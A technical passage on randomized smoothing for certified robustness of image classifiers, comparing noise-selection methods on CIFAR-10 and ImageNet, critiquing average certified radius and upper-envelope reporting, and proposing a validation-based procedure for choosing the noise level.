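The next table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, with 10,000 noisy copies per vote. The constant-noise models use the off-the-shelf denoiser and classifier. The cascade and both dual systems choose among σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

| Method | r = 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
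| Constant σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Dual, off-the-shelf | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

The fine-tuned dual system beats the cascade at every positive radius in the table, by about 6 points at radii 0.5 and 0.75, but its clean accuracy is 6 points lower. The paper reports gains in relative terms, so the improvement from 39.2 to 45.3 percent appears as 15.6 percent.

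The dual system's lead over the cascade is less certain at large radii. At radius 1.25, Jeong and Shin report 20.1 percent certified accuracy for the cascade in their own experiments, while in this comparison the cascade reaches 16.0 percent and the dual system 17.8. Jeong and Shin used a transformer pre-trained on images and text, so differences between the classifiers may explain part of the gap.

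The paper claims that its dual system achieves a combination of results at small and large radii that no single constant σ can. The table supports only a narrow version of this claim. The constant σ = 0.5 model has higher certified accuracy than the fine-tuned dual system at radii 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25, and the σ = 0.25 model has even higher accuracy at radii 0 and 0.5. The fine-tuned dual system has the highest certified accuracy only at radii 1.75 and above, where σ = 0.5 certifies nothing. Its advantage over σ = 1.0 at those radii may come from fine-tuning, which the constant-noise models did not receive. Without fine-tuning, the dual system has lower certified accuracy than σ = 1.0 at radii 1.25 and above.

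The dual system gives a single classifier with 70.5 percent clean accuracy and some certificates at radius 2.0. A constant σ = 1.0 also gives certificates at that radius, but with a clean accuracy of 48 percent.

On ImageNet, the dual system chooses only between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0:

| Method | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
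| Constant σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, off-the-shelf | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

At every radius in the ImageNet table, one of the two constant-noise models certifies more images than the fine-tuned dual system. The σ = 0.5 model is ahead from radius 0 to 1.5, and the σ = 1.0 model is 7 points ahead at 2.0. The cascade also does much better than the dual system at 2.0. All the figures are multiples of 0.2 percent, which suggests a test on 500 images. The gap of 0.4 points at radius 0 would then be two images.

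The extra vote also takes time. On one graphics processor, certifying an input takes 14.1 seconds on average with constant noise and 22.6 with the dual method, an increase of about 60 percent. The cascade averages 20.2 seconds, but its time ranges from 14.1 seconds for one level to 42.2 for three.

A likely reason for the modest results is that the estimator has to choose σ from copies of the input with at least as much noise as the largest candidate. The final certified radius also can't exceed the radius within which that choice is guaranteed not to change. Constant noise avoids this limit because σ is the same for every input.

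The choice of candidates supports this explanation. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the off-the-shelf models. The estimator's noise is always the largest candidate.

| Candidate levels | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 only (constant) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.5 | 78.4 | 48.4 | 25.9 | 11.6 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 69.3 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
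| 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 | 66.4 | 35.0 | 15.7 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

(The paper gives the clean accuracy of the three-level system as 68.3 percent in one table and 69.3 in another.)

With two candidates, the dual system gains 5 points of clean accuracy over a constant σ = 0.5 and loses 1 to 3 points of certified accuracy at radii 0.5 and 1.0. Adding σ = 1.0 makes certificates at radius 2.0 possible but lowers certified accuracy by 4 to 9 points at the smaller radii. Adding σ = 0.75 as a fourth candidate lowers certified accuracy further at every radius in the table, although the estimator's noise stays at 1.0. More candidates make it harder for the estimator to pick the right σ and to reach the large majority needed for a useful R_σ.

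## Reporting results across noise levels and selecting one

A dual system can look better than a constant σ at one radius and worse at another, and the same is true of any two constant noise levels. Choosing between noise levels therefore starts with comparing their full certified accuracy curves.

### Reading a certified accuracy curve

The certified accuracy curve starts at the clean accuracy at radius 0. Over each interval of radii, it falls by the share of test images that are classified correctly and have a certified radius in that interval, so its slope shows how the radii are distributed. For the CIFAR-10 classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy is 77 percent at radius 0, 61 percent at 0.25, 42 percent at 0.5 and 25 percent at 0.75. So 16 percent of the test images are classified correctly with a radius below 0.25, 19 percent with a radius between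 0.25 and 0.5, and 17 percent with a radius between 0.5 and 0.75. Another 25 percent have radii between 0.75 and the ceiling of 0.95, where the curve drops to zero.

The size of that last drop shows how much the ceiling matters. At σ = 0.25, a quarter of the images are close to the ceiling, so more noisy copies or a larger σ could enlarge many radii. At σ = 1.0, the ceiling is 3.81, but a Gaussian-trained network tested by Sun and colleagues certifies only 2.3 percent of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2.5, so more copies would change little.

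Where two curves meet, the two classifiers certify the same number of images at that radius, but not necessarily the same images. The certified accuracy is also slightly uncertain. Cohen and colleagues' correction for wrong certificates would lower a certified accuracy of 43 percent to 42.8 percent on 10,000 test images and to 42.0 percent on 500, at 99.9 percent confidence. The correction does not cover the larger uncertainty from the choice of test images.

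### Single figures and tables

The shortest way to report results is to give one certified accuracy at one σ. For example, Cohen and colleagues report 49 percent at radius 0.5 on ImageNet in their abstract. Readers cannot tell from this figure that the classifier has a clean accuracy of 67 percent, or that it certifies nothing at radius 1.0.

A table with a row for each σ avoids most of these problems, because each row describes a classifier that somebody could deploy. It still omits certified accuracy between the listed radii, including the radius where it drops to zero, and differences between classes, which are large at high noise. Many papers print the best entry in each column in bold, which encourages readers to credit one classifier with the strengths of several.

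### The upper envelope

The upper envelope explicitly takes the highest certified accuracy at each radius over all the noise levels tested. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, used envelopes to compare noise shapes, including Gaussian, Laplace and uniform. They trained models over the same range of noise variances for each shape and plotted the best result at every radius. For ℓ2 perturbations, the alternatives they tried performed about as well as Gaussian noise but did not surpass it.

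An envelope suits comparisons between noise shapes, because a shape should not rank lower just because someone tested it at an unfavorable σ. Sun and colleagues recommend envelopes for comparing training methods for a similar reason. At each radius, the envelope gives the result a developer would get by fixing that radius first and then building the best model for it.

The envelope is much less useful to someone who has to deploy one classifier. This is the envelope of the 2019 CIFAR-10 results, in percent, with the classifier behind each point:

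| Radius | Upper envelope | σ | Clean accuracy of that classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 83 | 0.12 | 83 |
| 0.25 | 61 | 0.25 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 0.50 | 66 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.50 | 66 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 0.50 or 1.00 | 66 or 47 |
| 1.25 | 17 | 1.00 | 47 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 1.00 | 47 |

None of the four classifiers comes close to combining 83 percent clean accuracy with 14 percent certified accuracy at radius 1.5, though a reader of the first two columns might expect one to. The envelope averages 38.9 percent over the seven radii, compared with 34.3 percent for the best single classifier. Printing σ and the clean accuracy beside each point, as Cohen and colleagues do in their summary for ImageNet, removes the ambiguity with almost no extra effort.

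Testing more noise levels can also raise an envelope but cannot lower it. Without σ = 0.12, the envelope above would start at 77 percent instead of 83, although the other classifiers would be the same. A fair comparison of two methods therefore requires the same set of noise levels for both.

Choosing the best σ on the test set adds a further bias, because the σ that scores highest at each radius may do so partly by chance. Suppose three noise levels all have a true certified accuracy of 40 percent. If their errors are independent, the highest of the three measured accuracies will be almost 2 points too high on average with 500 test images, and about 0.4 points too high with 10,000. In practice the bias should be smaller, because all three classifiers are tested on the same images and tend to fail on the same ones. The effect is minor on the full CIFAR-10 test set, but on the usual 500 ImageNet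 images it can be as large as the differences between methods.

### Average certified radius

Average certified radius (ACR) gives a single figure for each σ, so results are easy to rank. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on general smoothing methods published at four major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them adapted the model and claimed the best results to date, and seven of those ten based the claim on ACR alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

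Sun and colleagues argue that the field should stop using ACR. They prove that a classifier that always returns the same class can have an arbitrarily large ACR with enough noisy copies. Every copy gets the same label, so each image of that class has a radius equal to the ceiling. With ten equally common classes and 100,000 copies, the ACR is a tenth of the ceiling, or 0.38σ.

For a fixed σ, the theorem matters little in practice because the ceiling grows so slowly with the number of copies. At σ = 1.0, this classifier would need about 10²⁴ copies per image to reach an ACR of 1.0. Raising σ to 2.7 brings its ACR above 1.0 with no extra copies. That is higher than the ACR of any CIFAR-10 classifier tested by Sun and colleagues, but its clean accuracy is 10 percent. Yang and colleagues make the same point without ACR, noting that if robustness were all that mattered, the best choice would be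 extremely wide noise, which makes the smoothed classifier roughly constant and useless.

Even for real classifiers, which are not constant, ACR can favour a large σ for reasons few users would accept. ACR is the area under the certified accuracy curve, so a percentage point of certified accuracy between radii 2.0 and 2.5 adds as much as one between 0 and 0.5. Only a classifier with a large σ can certify any inputs at the larger radii.

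The CIFAR-10 results of Sun and colleagues show how much this affects the choice. Their Gaussian baseline trains on four noisy copies of each image at a time, which makes it stronger than the Gaussian-trained networks in the earlier tables. The last row gives results for a method they designed to raise ACR.

| Training | ACR, σ = 0.25 | ACR, σ = 0.5 | ACR, σ = 1.0 | Clean accuracy, σ = 0.5 | Clean accuracy, σ = 1.0 |
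| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.534 | 68.7% | 51.5% |
| MACER | 0.529 | 0.680 | 0.760 | 64.7% | 39.5% |
| SmoothMix | 0.543 | 0.738 | 0.788 | 60.6% | 42.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.815 | 62.3% | 43.2% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.564 | 0.760 | 0.844 | 59.3% | 42.0% |

ACR is highest at σ = 0.5 for Gaussian training and at σ = 1.0 for the other six methods in the paper. But with CAT-RS, the σ = 0.5 classifier has higher certified accuracy at every listed radius up to 1.5, and the σ = 1.0 classifier is ahead only from 1.75. The σ = 1.0 classifier has an ACR of 0.815, of which about 0.21 comes from radii above 1.91, where the σ = 0.5 classifier cannot certify anything. Up to that radius, the area under the certified accuracy curve is 0.757 for σ = 0.5 and only about 0.60 for σ = 1.0. Someone who doesn't need certificates above 1.91 would lose 19 points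 of clean accuracy by choosing σ by ACR.

These figures also show that the noise level at which ACR peaks depends on training, since the other methods had not reached their peaks by σ = 0.5. Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the decline in ACR at high noise to vanishing decision regions, which may contribute but do not fully explain where the peak falls. The peak is therefore a poor guide to how much noise a dataset can tolerate.

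### Easy images and hard images

The last row of the table comes from an experiment on whether a method can raise ACR by neglecting hard images. Raising an image's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to its radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues therefore changed Gaussian training in three ways:

1. After 60 or 70 passes through the data, drop the training images whose vote share is below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ.
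2. Train more often on images that already have large certified radii.
3. Search for noise of the same length as a random sample that makes the network fail, so that training still finds mistakes on easy images.

This gives the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels. It also trains on less of the data as the noise increases, keeping 91 percent of the images at σ = 0.25, 80 percent at σ = 0.5 and 58 percent at σ = 1.0.

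The experiment shows that a classifier can have a high ACR while giving up on many images, and that the incentive to do so is stronger at high noise. The gains may still be useful. Sun and colleagues note that these methods certify more images at large radii and that the field has made real progress. Such a classifier could be the right one for a user who needs a large radius and can tolerate many errors, but that user would need to see the curve, because the ACR does not show how accuracy changes with radius.

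### How the number of noisy copies changes the ranking

ACR can rank two classifiers differently depending on how many noisy copies CERTIFY uses. Sun and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes and σ = 1.0. One classifier always returns the same class. The other gives every image a vote share of 0.9 for the correct class. These are their ACRs:

| Noisy copies | Always the same class | Vote share of 0.9 on every image |
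| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With 100,000 copies, the constant classifier scores 1.9 against the other classifier's 1.3, even though it mislabels half of the images and the other mislabels none.

The ranking of noise levels can change in the same way, even for a single image. Suppose an image has a vote share of 0.9999 at σ = 0.25 and 0.80 at σ = 1.0. With 100,000 copies and a typical count, the radii are 0.87 and 0.83, so σ = 0.25 gives the larger radius. With 1,000 copies, the vote at σ = 0.25 is probably unanimous, but the radius is then only 0.62, the maximum for that many copies, while σ = 1.0 gives 0.70. Using fewer copies to save time when choosing σ can therefore lead to choosing too much noise.

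To make results usable at any number of copies, Sun and colleagues suggest publishing the distribution of vote shares over the test set, measured with a large number of copies. Readers can then calculate the certified accuracy for a smaller number without running the network again. In their example, σ is 1.0, the radius is 0.5, and the user can run only 100 copies with α = 0.01. Certifying that radius then requires a vote share of about 0.81. With their method, 31.6 percent of the images have at least that share. This is the expected certified accuracy, compared with 36.5 percent for 100,000 copies and α = 0.001.

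They also propose calling one model better than another if more of its images exceed each vote share from 0.5 to 1. This works only when both models use the same σ. A vote share of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25 and 1.28 at σ = 1.0, so comparing models across noise levels requires converting the shares into radii first.

### A procedure for choosing σ

A stated purpose makes it possible to compare noise levels without relying on ACR or an envelope. The procedure has four steps:

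1. List the radii that matter, r₁ to r_k, and give each a weight w_i, with weights that add up to 1. Radius 0 should normally be on the list.
2. Rule out every σ whose ceiling is below the largest radius on the list.
3. Set a floor for clean accuracy and rule out every σ that falls below it on validation images, which are images kept out of both training and the final test.
4. Among the remaining noise levels, choose the one with the highest score S(σ) = Σ w_i C_σ(r_i) on the same validation images, where C_σ(r_i) is the certified accuracy at radius r_i.

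If each weight w_i is the share of inputs that will face a perturbation shorter than r_i, regardless of which images those are, the score is a lower bound on the expected accuracy, apart from sampling error. ACR corresponds to weighting all radii equally, with no upper limit.

The ceiling on the certified radius needs its own step because a classifier can score well overall while certifying nothing at one radius. Suppose 90 percent of inputs are unperturbed and 10 percent face perturbations of up to 0.5. On the 2019 CIFAR-10 figures, σ = 0.12 scores 74.7 and σ = 0.25 scores 73.5, even though the σ = 0.12 classifier certifies nothing at radius 0.5.

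Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, turn the ceiling into a formula for σ. If ℓ is the lower confidence bound after a unanimous vote, the σ whose ceiling is exactly r is

σ = r/Φ⁻¹(ℓ)

They used it for changes such as fog, blur and pixelation. A generator network produces each change from a list of numbers, and they added the smoothing noise to those numbers instead of the pixels. The radii and noise levels are therefore on a different scale from those for pixel noise, but the formula is the same. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, Φ⁻¹(ℓ) is 3.20, and target radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 give σ = 0.84, 1.22 and 3.19. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

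| σ | Target radius | Clean accuracy | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.84 | 2.7 | 93.8 | 34.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.22 | 3.9 | 94.0 | 66.1 | 15.3 | 0 |
| 3.19 | 10.2 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 39.4 | 0 |

The three σ values certify only 34.7, 15.3 and 0 percent of images at their respective target radii, because an image needs a unanimous vote to reach that radius. At radii 2.7 and 3.9, a larger σ certifies many more images. (The 86.7 percent at radius 2.7 equals the clean accuracy in the same row, so it may be a copying error.) The formula therefore gives the smallest σ worth testing, and the best one is usually larger. With 100,000 copies, doubling σ from this minimum lowers the required vote share from nearly 100 percent to about 97 percent.

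At the speeds Cohen and colleagues report, certifying 1,000 validation images with 100,000 noisy copies of each takes about 4 hours per noise level on CIFAR-10 and 31 hours on ImageNet. If 15 percent of images are certified at a given radius for only one of two classifiers, the measured difference between their certification rates has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points on 1,000 images. It would take about 6,000 images for a true difference of one point to equal two standard errors.

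### The procedure applied to CIFAR-10

The 2019 CIFAR-10 table can illustrate the procedure, but its figures come from the test set, so they could not support a real choice of σ. The next table weights all listed radii in a range equally, and the radii are 0.25 apart. The minimum σ assumes 100,000 noisy copies of each input.

| Radii | Minimum σ | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 | Choice |
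| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0.25 | 0.07 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 60.5 | 44.0 | 0.12 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.13 | ruled out | 60.0 | 54.7 | 40.7 | 0.25 |
| 0 to 1.5 | 0.39 | ruled out | ruled out | 34.3 | 29.0 | 0.50 |

Three different noise levels can be selected from the same four classifiers, depending only on which radii are given weight. Even when radii up to 1.5 are given weight, σ = 1.0 is not selected, because its higher certified accuracy at 1.25 and 1.5 does not make up for its lower accuracy at 0 to 0.75.

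A clean accuracy floor of 60 percent would leave all three choices unchanged. A floor of 70 percent would leave no candidate for the range up to 1.5, since the two classifiers that meet it cannot certify radii as large as 1.5. The user would then have to lower the floor, give up the largest radii or find a better base classifier. A classifier can also meet an overall floor while failing on one class, so an application in which every class matters needs a floor for the worst class too.

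Choosing σ by certified accuracy at a single radius can sacrifice a lot of clean accuracy for a small gain. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy is 43 percent with σ = 0.5 and 42 percent with σ = 0.25, but clean accuracy is eleven points lower with σ = 0.5. If only radius 0 (clean accuracy) and radius 0.5 are weighted, σ = 0.5 has the higher score only when radius 0.5 gets more than eleven twelfths of the weight. The published figures are rounded to whole points, so the true gain at radius 0.5 could be close to zero.

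The best σ also depends on how the networks were trained. With the stronger Gaussian training of Sun and colleagues, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 50.0 percent for σ = 0.25 and 45.7 percent for σ = 0.5, so the smaller σ gives both higher clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy at that radius. A σ chosen from another group's table may be wrong for a new model, so the comparison has to use the classifiers that are available.

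After σ is chosen on validation data, the test set should be used only once, to measure the chosen classifier. The published result should include the classifier's full certified accuracy curve, the noise levels used for training and smoothing, the number of noisy copies, α, and the number of test images.
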